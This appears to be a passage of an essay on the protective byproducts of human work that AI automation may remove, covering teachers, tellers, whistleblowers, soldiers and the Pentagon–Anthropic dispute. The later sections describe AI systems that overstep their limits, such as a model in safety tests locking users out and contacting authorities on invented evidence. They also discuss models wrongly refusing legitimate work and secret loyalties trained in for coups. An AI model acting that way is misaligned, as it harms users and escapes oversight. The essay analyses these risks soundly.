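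Reports fell in other countries too. In April 2020 German schools reported less than half the usual number of child protection cases, according to *Changes in mental health in the German child and adolescent population*. Reports of violence against children fell sharply in a study of nearly 11,000 Chilean schools, according to Rutgers University–Newark's *COVID-19 School Closures Curbed Reporting of Child Violence Incidents in Chile* (2025).

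### How many of the missing reports were about real abuse?

Reports are a poor measure of harm. Finkelhor, Saito and Jones (2026) note that reports to US agencies have increased over time while the number of confirmed cases has fallen. Baron and colleagues therefore estimate how many of the missing reports investigators would have confirmed. They extend the Florida result to the whole country and apply the 20% to 22% rate at which investigators confirm reports from school staff, which gives roughly 40,000 cases in two months.

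That is probably too high, because Baron and colleagues apply the confirmation rate to all allegations. The rate comes from a federal database whose case records cover only allegations that agencies accepted for a response. In 2019, agencies accepted 54.5% of all allegations.

| Step | March and April 2020, national |
|---|---|
| Allegations expected | 786,900 |
| Missing, at 27% | 212,500 |
| Of these, accepted for a response, at 54.5% | 115,800 |
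| Of these, confirmed, at 20% to 22% | 23,000 to 25,000 |

The corrected figure is also rough. It would be too low if pandemic stress increased abuse, or if many of the missing reports would have come from people such as police officers, whose reports investigators confirm more often. But it implies that about nine in ten of the missing allegations would not have led to a confirmed case.

The following school year provides a better comparison, because some districts reopened while others continued to teach online. *The Unintended Cost of Distance Learning* (Kim, 2025) uses difference-in-differences to compare US counties with more and less remote schooling in 2020–21. The number of school-aged children reported as possible victims fell by 7.2% more in the counties with more remote schooling. This difference came mainly from fewer reports by school staff, and there was no such difference for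 children under five. Many remote pupils still saw a teacher on a screen, but this apparently didn't let staff notice as much as they would in person.

The number of confirmed cases did not differ significantly between the two groups of counties. The missing reports may mostly have been ones that investigators would have dismissed, or abuse may have increased and offset the loss of reports. Kim favours the second explanation because deaths related to maltreatment rose by 13.4% among school-aged children in counties with more remote schooling.

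That would be the most serious consequence of lost contact, but the evidence is indirect. Federal child protection data don't show the county where a child died, so Kim used death certificates and counted homicides and accidents that were more likely to involve maltreatment. US homicides rose sharply in 2020, and many large cities kept their schools remote for longer, so killings of teenagers that had nothing to do with their parents could explain part of the increase. Deaths also stayed high after schools reopened. Kim reads this as lasting harm from undetected abuse, but it would also fit a separate rise in violence.

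*An Unintended Abolition* (Arons, 2022) reaches the opposite conclusion using data from New York City, where school staff had made more than a quarter of the calls to the hotline. Reports, court cases and removals of children from their parents all fell during the shutdown, and so did child deaths. Arons found no surge of reports in autumn 2020 and no rise in the share that investigators confirmed, and concludes that children were just as safe. But most of the city's pupils were still learning from home that autumn, so teachers had not regained their usual contact with them. Families also received more government money than usual, which could have reduced neglect and hidden any harm from the loss of monitoring.

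Studies that try to measure maltreatment itself don't settle whether it rose during the pandemic. *Child maltreatment during the COVID-19 pandemic* summarises a review that found 13 studies showing an increase and eight showing a decrease, though many of the eight relied on official reports. *Home, but Left Alone* reports that researchers in Georgia found more neglect but no overall rise in other kinds of maltreatment. The researchers warn that a child's injuries may have healed before anyone outside the family saw them. Vermeulen, Alink and van Berkel (2022), in *Child Maltreatment During School and Childcare Closure Due to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed Dutch teachers and childcare workers and estimated that emotional neglect tripled, with no significant change in other types. But the survey relied on people who had lost contact with the children, and its definition of emotional neglect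 included missed education, which is likely to increase when schools close.

The closures clearly reduced reporting. They probably prevented thousands of reports of real cases, along with many more reports that would have led nowhere. It is still uncertain whether more children came to serious harm as a result.

### The costs of human noticing

A mistaken report can bring an investigator to a family's home and make parents afraid to confide in a school. These harms fall unevenly. Arons reports that Black and Latinx children make up 60% of New York City's children but 90% of those named in investigations. Poverty explains part of the gap. Most reports concern neglect, which can be hard to distinguish from poverty, and poor families rely more on public services, so they meet more people who have a duty to report suspected abuse or neglect. But among neighbourhoods with similar poverty rates,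 those with more Black and Latinx residents had more investigations.

The American Federation of Teachers, a union, argued that mandatory reporting "may do more harm than good" and said it would prefer schools to connect families with support (AFT, 2025). A reply in Education Week (2025) pointed out that 43.9% of teachers viewed their experience of reporting positively and 28.9% negatively. These figures are encouraging for teachers but don't show whether the children were better off. Kappan, an education magazine, describes reporting as a draining duty for which few teachers have had much preparation.

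Any estimate of the byproduct's value should include these harms. The public may gain if automation mainly removes biased or mistaken reports, but the loss is large if it removes the only adult who would have noticed a serious injury. We can't tell these cases apart by counting reports.

### Bank tellers and loan officers

The main evidence on fraud from banks is a 2018 trial of BankSafe, an online course that AARP, an organisation for older Americans, developed for bank and credit union employees. The trial involved 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches. Over six months, trained employees reported suspected exploitation at four times the rate of an untrained control group, according to Virginia Tech, whose researchers evaluated the course. The trained employees also saved customers 12 times as much money per person, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines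 with BankSafe Training* (2019).

A single case could change the 12-fold figure substantially. Virginia Tech's *Tough on Crime* (2020) reports that the trained group stopped nearly $1 million from leaving customers' accounts, 16 times the total for the untrained control group, which therefore saved only about $60,000. American Banker's *Banks get help from AARP to spot elder abuse* gives the average victim's loss as $120,000. If the control group had prevented one more loss of that size, the ratio would have dropped from 16 to between five and six. The fourfold difference in reporting is more reliable, provided the trained branches weren't already more vigilant.

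The trial shows that tellers can stop fraud, but suggests that without training they notice or report relatively little of it. It doesn't measure how much fraud increases when a branch closes, which we would need to know to value the byproduct.

A loan officer may know that a shop owner with untidy accounts always pays suppliers on time. In *Are Credit Markets Still Local?*, Nguyen (2019) used bank mergers as a natural experiment to test whether such local contact matters. When two merging banks have branches near each other, the new bank often closes one branch for reasons that have little to do with how local businesses are doing. Nguyen compared neighbourhoods that were more exposed to such closures in the 2000s with less exposed ones in the same county.

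After a bank branch closed, new lending to small businesses fell by $453,000 a year, or about 10%, from a base of $4.7 million. The decline lasted up to six years and was limited to within about six miles of the branch. Other banks evidently didn't know enough about these businesses, or didn't want them enough as customers, to replace the lost loans.

This is good evidence that a branch produced something a more distant one could not. Its knowledge of borrowers is less purely a byproduct than a teacher's vigilance, because the bank profits from it, though employees and neighbours of the businesses benefit too. The study doesn't show how many of the lost loans would have been repaid. Chicago Policy Review's *In Small-Business Lending, Technology Hasn’t Replaced Face-to-Face Contact* draws a lesson about technology in general, but the closures happened before online lenders and AI could assess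 a business from its daily transactions, so the effect may well be smaller now.

### Postal workers

Postal workers pass nearly every home, including those of people who see almost no one else. There are many stories of carriers who noticed uncollected mail and found someone injured inside. Since 1982, residents in the United States have been able to sign up for Carrier Alert, a programme in which their carrier reports such signs to a local agency.

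Some postal companies now sell this attention. In France, families can pay La Poste to have a carrier visit an elderly parent one or more times a week and report back. Carriers in Jersey ask the people they visit a few set questions about how they are and pass on any requests to health services or relatives. Japan Post offers a monthly visit of about half an hour, and the employee then sends the family a report.

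Such services show that some people value the contact enough to pay for it. The evidence that they prevent harm is mostly anecdotal, so they are a much weaker case than the school closures. A five-minute conversation costs little when the carrier is already at the door with a letter, but if letters stop, the fee has to cover the whole journey. Denmark's postal company delivered its last letters at the end of 2025. A paid service can also miss people nobody thought to enrol, who may be the most isolated.

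### Can AI do the noticing?

Software is already better placed than people to detect some problems. A bank's fraud system can check every payment at any hour and compare it with years of earlier ones, while a teller sees only customers who come in. When a stranger tricks someone into sending money abroad, the payment often looks unusual. Closing branches may therefore do little harm in cases of this kind of fraud, if the bank acts on the system's warnings.

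Theft by relatives is harder to detect. Family members commit 60% of elder abuse, according to American Banker, and many older people legitimately need a relative's help with money. A daughter who steals from her mother's account may leave much the same records as one who pays her mother's bills. A teller might notice that the daughter answers every question for her mother. Detection software learns from confirmed cases, and victims may be reluctant to accuse their own children. If tellers supply many of the confirmed cases, closing branches makes the software worse at finding new ones.

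Sensors have a similar limitation. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer Zojirushi has offered a kettle that notifies the family when an elderly relative uses it. This gives the family a kind of daily contact, and they soon learn what is normal. They might suspect a fall if the kettle goes unused, but its regular use won't alert them to unpaid bills or a frightening new lodger. A postal worker might notice either problem without looking for it.

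A general AI model can read a conversation and judge whether anything seems wrong, so the usual objection that software finds only what its designers specified is becoming less convincing. An AI tutor that talked to the same child every day could keep a detailed record of what was normal for that child and notice a change in mood. It wouldn't see a bruise without a camera, but the child might tell it things they would never tell a teacher.

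An AI system that noticed signs of abuse would still need someone to report them to. OpenAI introduced alerts in 2025 that can notify a parent when a teenager's conversation with ChatGPT suggests a risk of self-harm. Alerting a parent is sensible in many cases, but it could endanger a child whose parent is the abuser. Sending alerts to child protection agencies instead would require rules about how certain the system must be and who checks its judgment.

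Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms, because most children are not being abused. Suppose that 10 of a school's 1,000 pupils are victims. Software flags eight of them, but also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 children. Only 14% of its alerts are correct. Across roughly 50 million pupils in US public schools, the same error rate would produce about 2.5 million false alarms. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), agencies received 4.365 million referrals in 2024 and accepted 47.1% of them, so they would need many more staff to investigate all the extra referrals.

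When software does the noticing, it also becomes surveillance. A teacher's vague worry usually leaves no record unless it becomes serious enough to report, but software may store every conversation that led to an alert. A school, the police or a hacker could later use those records for something else. Some US schools already scan pupils' messages and documents for signs of violence or self-harm. If children know that an AI tutor may report them, some will stop confiding in it. A system that learns from past reports may also repeat their bias and apply it to every family, not only those one teacher meets.

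Combining people and software would avoid some of these problems. A bank could have software flag an unusual payment and a trained employee phone the customer before releasing the money. But an employee who has never met the customer will find it hard to tell from one call whether the customer is frightened or always sounds that way.

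## Does needing employees' cooperation restrain organisations?

Employees also notice what their own employer does. Suppose a hospital wants to bill the government for operations that never took place. It needs surgeons to sign false records, clerks to enter them and accountants to overlook the pattern. Any of these people may refuse, stall, resign or tell someone outside. The hospital pays them for medicine and bookkeeping, and the public gets some protection against fraud as a byproduct. The protection weakens as the hospital needs fewer people.

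If *n* people know about the fraud, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 50 people know about wrongdoing and each has a 2% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is 64%. If AI does most of the work and only five people know, it falls to 10%. Fear can have the same effect as automation, since 50 people with a 0.2% chance each also give about 10%. These figures assume that employees decide independently, but real employees watch what happens to the first colleague who speaks up.

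Employees usually restrain an employer less by refusing to take part in wrongdoing than by reporting it. One person can expose a fraud at a hospital, but one person's refusal to sign stops it only if the hospital can't find anyone else who will.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The best-known evidence comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* by Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009; published in the Journal of Finance in 2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought each one to light.

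| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees exposed as many frauds as the auditors and the SEC put together, although detecting fraud was not their job. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to employees' easier access to information. An investigator has to search for fraud, while an employee may come across it during ordinary work.

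The 17% may be too low, since a fraud exposed by a reporter who got a secret tip from an employee would be credited to the media. It also leaves out frauds that managers never attempted because they expected someone to talk. But every company in the sample had found enough people to go along with the alleged fraud until someone exposed it, and nobody knows how many frauds stayed hidden.

Among whistleblowers who gave their names, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. But Dyck and colleagues found no sign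 that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

Later research also suggests that employees are more willing to report problems when they have less to lose from retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, two of the economists behind the study of newspaper closures and company violations, found in 2021 that workers filed more safety complaints after their state raised unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. Apart from fearing retaliation, employees often don't know that regulators want their tips, or doubt that anyone will investigate them, as Heese and Leonelli (2025) point out in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*.

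A company that hands its bookkeeping to AI will have fewer employees who could notice a false invoice. It may also have better records, since software can log every change to the accounts. Whether fraud becomes easier will depend partly on whether anyone outside the company can read those logs. Automation would also prevent some wrongdoing by staff, because a clerk who no longer handles payments can't take bribes to speed them up.

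### Soldiers and officials

Governments depend on cooperation too. Chenoweth and Stephan (2011), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for the violent ones. They explain this partly by the ability of large peaceful movements to win over soldiers and officials, who then stop carrying out orders. In October 1989, for example, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in East Germany. The security forces waiting for them did not shoot, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

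Cause and effect are hard to separate here. Soldiers may abandon a government because they see it is already losing, in which case their refusal is partly a result of its collapse.

Refusal also fails when the government can find replacements. Earlier in 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers commanded the soldiers who killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

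Often hardly anyone refuses. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion of about 500 men that received orders in July 1942 to shoot the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at first. More dropped out during the shooting, which killed about 1,500 people in one day, but Browning estimates that at least 80% of the men assigned to shoot carried on.

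These cases suggest that soldiers protect people much better when they identify with them than when they have learned to despise or fear them. Governments can exploit this by sending in troops from another region or ethnic group. Needing human cooperation has stopped some atrocities, but it is not a reliable safeguard against future ones.

### Would states still serve people they didn't need?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments' dependence on people does much more than stop occasional crimes. People influence states, economies and other large systems explicitly, for instance by voting, and implicitly, because these systems need their labour. A government that needs productive taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to educate people and avoid provoking them. Kulveit and colleagues describe the state's apparent service to its citizens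 as a byproduct of this dependence.

They argue that AI removes this dependence step by step. As AI does more of the work, more tax comes from AI companies' profits and less from wages. Automated police forces and armies have fewer people who might disobey, and better surveillance lets a government stop protests before they grow. This can happen without anyone planning it, because countries and companies that keep people in these roles fall behind competitors that don't. Elections may continue, but politicians have less to lose by ignoring the result or weakening the rules. Eventually people may lose the ability to change course.

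The main historical evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and need less from their citizens. Many are undemocratic. But economists and political scientists still disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic, and Haber and Menaldo (2011) found no such effect when they followed individual countries over long periods. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This is somewhat reassuring, but the Norwegian state still taxes its workers heavily and needs them to run its services, so its example doesn't show how a state that needed nobody would behave.

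Retired people are a more everyday counterexample. Most of them no longer work or serve in the army, yet politicians in democracies are wary of cutting their pensions because retired people vote. This shows that formal rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners benefit from rules that workers also want to keep, since workers expect to retire themselves. The disagreement is about whether elections and courts would still protect people if almost nobody's labour were needed. No country has been in that situation, so existing evidence can't settle the question.

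*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual-disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. Technical progress has continued since Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The assumption that people will keep losing power is more doubtful, because those who see their influence shrinking still have years to use what is left of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult, since companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

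They also concede that states which depended on people have committed genocide. They argue that dependence still set a limit, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. That limit gives little protection to people living before the collapse, but losing it could still make things worse.

### AI-enabled coups

A coup could remove the same protection faster. A general who wants to seize power needs soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the country running and enough of the public to accept the result. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power without most of these people.

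They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader's orders, even illegal ones. Someone with access to an AI system's training could give it a secret loyalty that stays hidden while armies and ministries adopt the system. Or the leaders of one AI project could keep its most powerful abilities for themselves, and gain the equivalent of thousands of expert hackers, weapons designers and strategists whom nobody else can hire.

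The argument holds only if AI can replace the people whose refusal matters and the plotters control it while others can't respond. Both conditions could fail. Armies buy equipment slowly, so human soldiers would still threaten plotters for years after the first autonomous units arrived. If several companies have similar models, the government and its opponents can use AI to defend themselves. Any secret loyalties in the AI would also have to survive testing by every buyer. None of these obstacles is permanent, though, and competition between countries gives armies a reason to adopt AI quickly.

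One reader of the report raised a different problem on the forum LessWrong. Anyone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the means to do so, and would have few people left to control it. A misaligned AI system (one with goals its makers didn't intend) could then easily take power for itself. This risk may deter some plotters, but it is worse for everyone else, because a plotter who misjudges the AI could leave no human in charge.

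### The Pentagon and Anthropic

If employees no longer restrain organisations, AI systems or the companies that make them might. A 2026 dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, showed how a government may react to such restraint.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers and would never let them hold a veto over it. Anthropic kept the two limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

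Claude had not disobeyed a military order, and the limits were only contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it. Under Secretary Emil Michael nevertheless warned in a Pentagon memo that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also objected that Anthropic's leadership had questioned how the military used the model in an operation, though Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. In August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

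In September, an appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one in a separate case under a broader law. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing military functions. According to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that its motives didn't matter. Even without a remote switch, Anthropic decides during training how each new version will behave, and the military can't keep using old versions forever.

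Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for deliberate, deceptive sabotage, not for a company that openly enforces its own restrictions. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has overturned similar rulings before.

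The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a commander can't safely plan an operation around a tool that may stop working. Anthropic accepted that military decisions belong to the government. But the same argument would count against any limit a supplier built into a military AI system, including a refusal to help overthrow an elected government.

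The dispute also shows that a government can switch to another company's AI model much more easily than it can replace soldiers who might refuse orders on moral grounds. Even the California judge agreed that the Pentagon was free to switch. One company's limits therefore restrain a government very little unless competitors adopt the same limits or the law requires them.

### Should AI systems refuse or report?

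An AI system has no salary to lose, so the retaliation that silences employees wouldn't deter it. It could also read every invoice and order, while each employee sees only a few. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems in government and the military to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. These refusals would be most valuable where few people remain who could refuse.

AI systems can already behave somewhat like whistleblowers. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described tests in which the model was given access to email and told to take initiative. When it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, it sometimes locked users out of computer systems or wrote to journalists and the authorities. In one test, which involved a fictional company and drug trial, it tried to tell US regulators that the company was falsifying the trial's results.

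That test also shows the danger, because the model acted on invented documents, and a dishonest manager could plant similar ones to get a rival investigated. An employee who finds a strange payment can ask a colleague about it and may learn that the board approved it, but an AI system often sees only the files for its task.

False alarms would be a problem here, as they are for software that looks for signs of child abuse. If AI systems handled 100 million innocent workplace tasks a day and wrongly reported one in 10,000, they would make 10,000 false accusations a day, any of which could get someone fired.

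Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistake. If fifty employees each independently have a 2% chance of reporting a fraud, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them does, but if they are replaced by fifty copies of a model that all respond alike, the chance is only 2%. The copies could also all wrongly refuse legitimate work, which could stop that work at thousands of hospitals or army units on the same day.

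It is usually safer for an AI to refuse a task than to report it, because people can still do the task themselves and nobody outside the organisation hears an accusation. Refusing still has drawbacks. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but there may be no time for that during an epidemic or a battle.

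A sensible compromise is for an AI system to refuse openly, explain why and alert someone inside the organisation whose job is to investigate, such as an inspector general. A person would then check the facts before anyone outside received a report. This would work for most fraud by junior staff but fail when the people at the top are responsible, which is when refusal by employees has mattered most.

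People planning a coup could also retrain an AI system not to refuse, if they control its training. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that outsiders inspect powerful models for secret loyalties, and that no small group be able to change a military system's instructions alone. Both measures need money, access and expert staff, so someone would have to pay for a restraint that used to exist simply because armies needed soldiers.

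## How can a byproduct be detected before the work disappears?

Newspapers were cutting their newsrooms by the mid-1990s, and Craigslist started spreading to new cities in 2000. Good studies of what the public lost came much later, apart from work on single closures such as the Cincinnati Post's. The bond study appeared in 2020 and the first version of the Craigslist study in 2021.

Some of this delay was unavoidable, because a closure can take years to affect borrowing costs and corruption cases. But Djourelova and colleagues took their staff figures from industry yearbooks that ended in 2010, so someone could have done much of that work a decade sooner.

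Byproducts are easy to miss because they have no price, job descriptions don't mention them, and the people who benefit often don't know it. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of US adults thought their local news media were doing well financially. The harm can also take years to appear, as it does when firms stop training juniors.

### Asking outsiders

The easiest method is to ask who outside the firm would notice if a role vanished. In Stuff's example of a hotel doorman, taxi drivers, neighbouring shopkeepers and guests who come back late at night might say the doorman does much more than open the door.

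Asking the people who benefit works when they meet the worker and know what they get. Passengers could have told the Dutch tram companies what conductors did besides selling tickets. It works badly for a council reporter, because residents who never read the paper don't know that it may lower their town's borrowing costs. It also fails when the beneficiaries can't be identified yet, as with the future clients of a lawyer who is now 22. The answers don't show how large a benefit is, so they are best used as a list of things to measure.

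### Work-to-rule

Employees in a dispute sometimes do only what the written rules require. The political scientist James Scott describes in *Two Cheers for Anarchism* (2012) how Paris taxi drivers protested by obeying every traffic regulation, which brought traffic to a halt. Workers at Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker, went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing these were slower and gave worse results than the methods they had worked out themselves.

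In Scott's best example, which involves no labour dispute, two of the most useful employees in a typical East German factory did not appear on the organisation chart. One improvised repairs and spare parts. The other used factory money to stockpile soap powder, wine and other goods, which he traded for machinery that the official plan had not supplied. Anyone who used the chart to automate that factory would have left out both jobs.

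A firm could run a similar test without a dispute. It could give an AI system only the written procedures, have it work through copies of last month's cases, and record every point where it gets stuck or a colleague has to step in. A capable model may get past some gaps by guessing correctly, so the firm should also check which of the model's decisions the procedures don't cover.

A work-to-rule, in which staff do only what their contracts require, mainly exposes unwritten tasks that the paid output depends on. Firms have their own reasons to find those tasks, as Commonwealth Bank did within weeks of replacing its call staff. A work-to-rule may not reveal a byproduct that benefits only outsiders. For example, teachers who work to rule still see the same children every day and can still notice a bruise, so the action doesn't show that this protection would be lost if the teachers were replaced.

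### Strikes, outages and staggered introductions

Strikes and closures remove the worker completely, so they can reveal benefits that work-to-rule misses. But the paid work stops too, so if children do worse during a teachers' strike, the cause could be the missing lessons or the missing adult. The school closures of 2020 came closer to what AI might do, because most lessons continued online.

Strikes are also short. They can reveal benefits that disappear within days, such as order on a tram, but a corrupt official is unlikely to change plans because reporters are away for two weeks. Colleagues may also cover for someone they expect back. An outage of the AI system instead shows whether the remaining staff can still do the work without it.

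A planned introduction of AI offers a better test. A firm with 400 branches will rarely introduce it in all of them on the same day. If the firm chooses at random which branches go first, those still waiting become the comparison group for a difference-in-differences estimate. Random selection matters because managers would otherwise tend to start with the branches where they expect the fewest problems.

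The outcome should be measured with records that neither the firm nor the worker controls. A firm's own data mostly cover what it already manages. Records that depend on the worker can mislead. If a bank removed its tellers, for example, reports of fraud against elderly customers would probably fall even if the fraud increased.

This method can't detect effects that take longer to appear than the gap between the first and last branches getting AI. If every branch has AI after two years, the comparison can't show whether the firm is short of skilled people after fifteen. It also misses harm that spreads evenly across all branches, such as a shrinking pool of experienced workers in the whole region. Some products arrive everywhere at once, as AI Overviews nearly did, which leaves no comparison group.

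### Asking what people would pay

Surveys can put a value on something that has no price. A researcher might ask residents whether they would vote for a $20 annual tax to keep a reporter at council meetings. Many residents will need an explanation of what the reporter does for them, and how the researcher explains it can easily sway their answers.

Survey answers also tend to vary too little with quantity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Surveys are probably more reliable for benefits people have experienced themselves, such as a calmer tram ride, but they can't reveal a byproduct the researcher hasn't thought of.

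### What happened when Europe unbundled investment research

In 2018 the European Union deliberately ended a cross-subsidy for investment research, and economists could measure what followed. Brokerage firms employ analysts who study listed companies, forecast their earnings and recommend which shares to buy. Fund managers used to get this research when they traded through a broker, and their clients paid for both the research and the trading through a single commission.

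*The Effects of MiFID II on Sell-Side Analysts, Buy-Side Analysts, and Firms* (Fang, Hope and colleagues, 2020) explains why analysts' research needed support from commissions. The research is hard to keep private, so clients are reluctant to pay for it directly. Companies also benefit from it, because their shares tend to be easier to trade when analysts follow them. Commissions paid for research much as classified advertisements paid for council reporting.

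Regulators worried that free research gave fund managers a reason to choose a broker, or to trade more, at their clients' expense. From 3 January 2018 a law called MiFID II made fund managers pay for research separately. They could use their own profits or a budget agreed with clients, and they had to show that the research improved their investment decisions. Most paid for it themselves and became choosier. Research budgets fell by 20% to 30%, according to UK regulatory figures cited in *Research unbundling and market liquidity* (Fu, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023).

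Fang and colleagues compared European companies with US and Canadian ones, which the law did not directly affect. Relative to that group, the average European company lost 0.44 of its 7.19 analysts, or about 6%. In the first year, 238 of 3,142 European companies lost all their analysts.

The research that remained got better. Fang and colleagues found that the same analysts made more accurate forecasts for the same companies after the change. European share prices also moved more when these analysts issued recommendations, by about 3.1% over two days instead of 2.8%, though the difference was not statistically significant when closely matched cases were compared. Guo and Mota's *Should information be sold separately?* (2021) also found smaller forecast errors, and IR Magazine puts the improvement at 18%. Columbia Business School's *Unbundling of Analyst Research* (2020) attributes part of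 the improvement to less accurate analysts leaving. But a study summarised by the consultancy Risk Control found no systematic change in quality.

Some research also moved out of public view, much as a programmer's fix stays private when it comes from a chatbot. European fund managers hired more analysts of their own, who share their findings only with their employer. These analysts became more active on earnings calls, each asking roughly one more question than before.

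Critics had warned that small companies would suffer most, but the evidence conflicts. Fang and colleagues found the biggest losses at less important companies, including small ones. Guo and Mota found them at large companies, as did Lang, Pinto and Sul (2019), in *MiFID II unbundling and sell side analyst research*. Fu and colleagues compared London's Main Market with AIM, a market used mostly by smaller companies.

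| Study | Change in analysts per company | Where the losses were largest |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | −6.1% | Smaller companies and those with few institutional investors |
| Guo and Mota | −7.7% | Large companies |
| Lang and colleagues | Decrease | Larger, older companies |
| Fu and colleagues | −12% on the Main Market, +6% on AIM | Main Market |

The way Fang and colleagues defined "small" may explain part of the conflict. Small companies usually have few analysts, so they removed the part of company size that the number of analysts could predict. Their "small" companies were therefore small relative to the number of analysts covering them, and brokers may have cut such generous coverage first. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, found that small companies did not lose more research than larger ones and were no more likely to lose all of it.

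Another rule may have protected analyst coverage of AIM companies by requiring each company to retain an adviser. About three-quarters use the same firm as adviser and broker, and such firms often publish research on their clients. AIM companies also had little coverage to begin with, about 1.5 analysts each compared with 9.1 on the Main Market. Fu and colleagues also found signs that analysts moved to smaller companies as demand for research on large ones fell.

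The effect on trading is uncertain too. Fang and colleagues found that European shares became harder to trade but avoided drawing strong conclusions. ESMA found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for small companies relative to larger ones, but two other measures did not show small companies' shares becoming relatively harder to trade. Companies made up for some of the lost research. In a later version of their paper, Lang and colleagues (2023) found that companies that lost coverage held more frequent and informative events for investors. *The Effects of MiFID II on Voluntary Disclosure* reports that companies' own earnings forecasts became more thorough and reduced the harm to trading.

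Economists had first results by June 2019, about eighteen months after the law took effect. They were this fast because databases already recorded analysts' forecasts, the law had a known starting date, and North American companies provided a comparison. A planned introduction of AI could offer the same advantages if someone arranged beforehand to keep the records.

### The partial reversal

The change was hard to undo, even with early evidence. In 2021 the EU again allowed joint payment for research and trading, but only for research on companies worth up to €1 billion. According to McCann FitzGerald's *The Long and Winding Road (Back) to Bundling* (2026), few investment firms used the option because they didn't want to run two billing systems. *Directive (EU) 2024/2811* (2024) acknowledged that the decline of research had not slowed and removed the size limit from June 2026. Firms may still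 pay separately, and they must tell clients which method they use. The UK made similar changes in 2024 and extended them to more funds in 2025.

Fund managers have been slow to respond. McCann FitzGerald cites a Deloitte finding that 87% of UK asset managers expected clients to fund at least half of their research budgets indirectly within two years. But according to Carrodus (2026), who runs a company that sells data on research prices, only some smaller firms had switched by summer 2026. Many large managers were ready to follow a competitor, but none wanted to be the first to tell clients they would be paying for research again.

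Meanwhile, experienced analysts have left the industry and fund managers have built their own research teams, so restoring the old payment method may not bring back the old research. It also isn't obvious that either should be restored. The investor group Better Finance (2025) objects that joint payments make costs less transparent to clients, and the accuracy results suggest that some of the research Europe lost had little value.

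### A worked audit: clinic receptionists

Suppose a health service plans to replace one receptionist at each of 400 clinics with AI that answers the phones and books appointments. The figures in this example are illustrative. The audit starts with a list of what receptionists might do besides booking, drawn up by asking patients, nurses, hospitals and the receptionists themselves.

| Possible byproduct | Outcome recorded elsewhere | Can a one-year trial measure it? |
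|---|---|---|
| Hears that a caller is seriously ill and finds them an early appointment | Emergency hospital admissions that earlier treatment could have prevented | Yes |
| Notices that several families have the same stomach illness | Time until health officials detect an outbreak | Probably not, because outbreaks are rare |
| Chats with lonely patients | Independent survey of patients | Yes, but the benefit is hard to value |
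| Starts a career in healthcare | Employment records | No, because it takes years |

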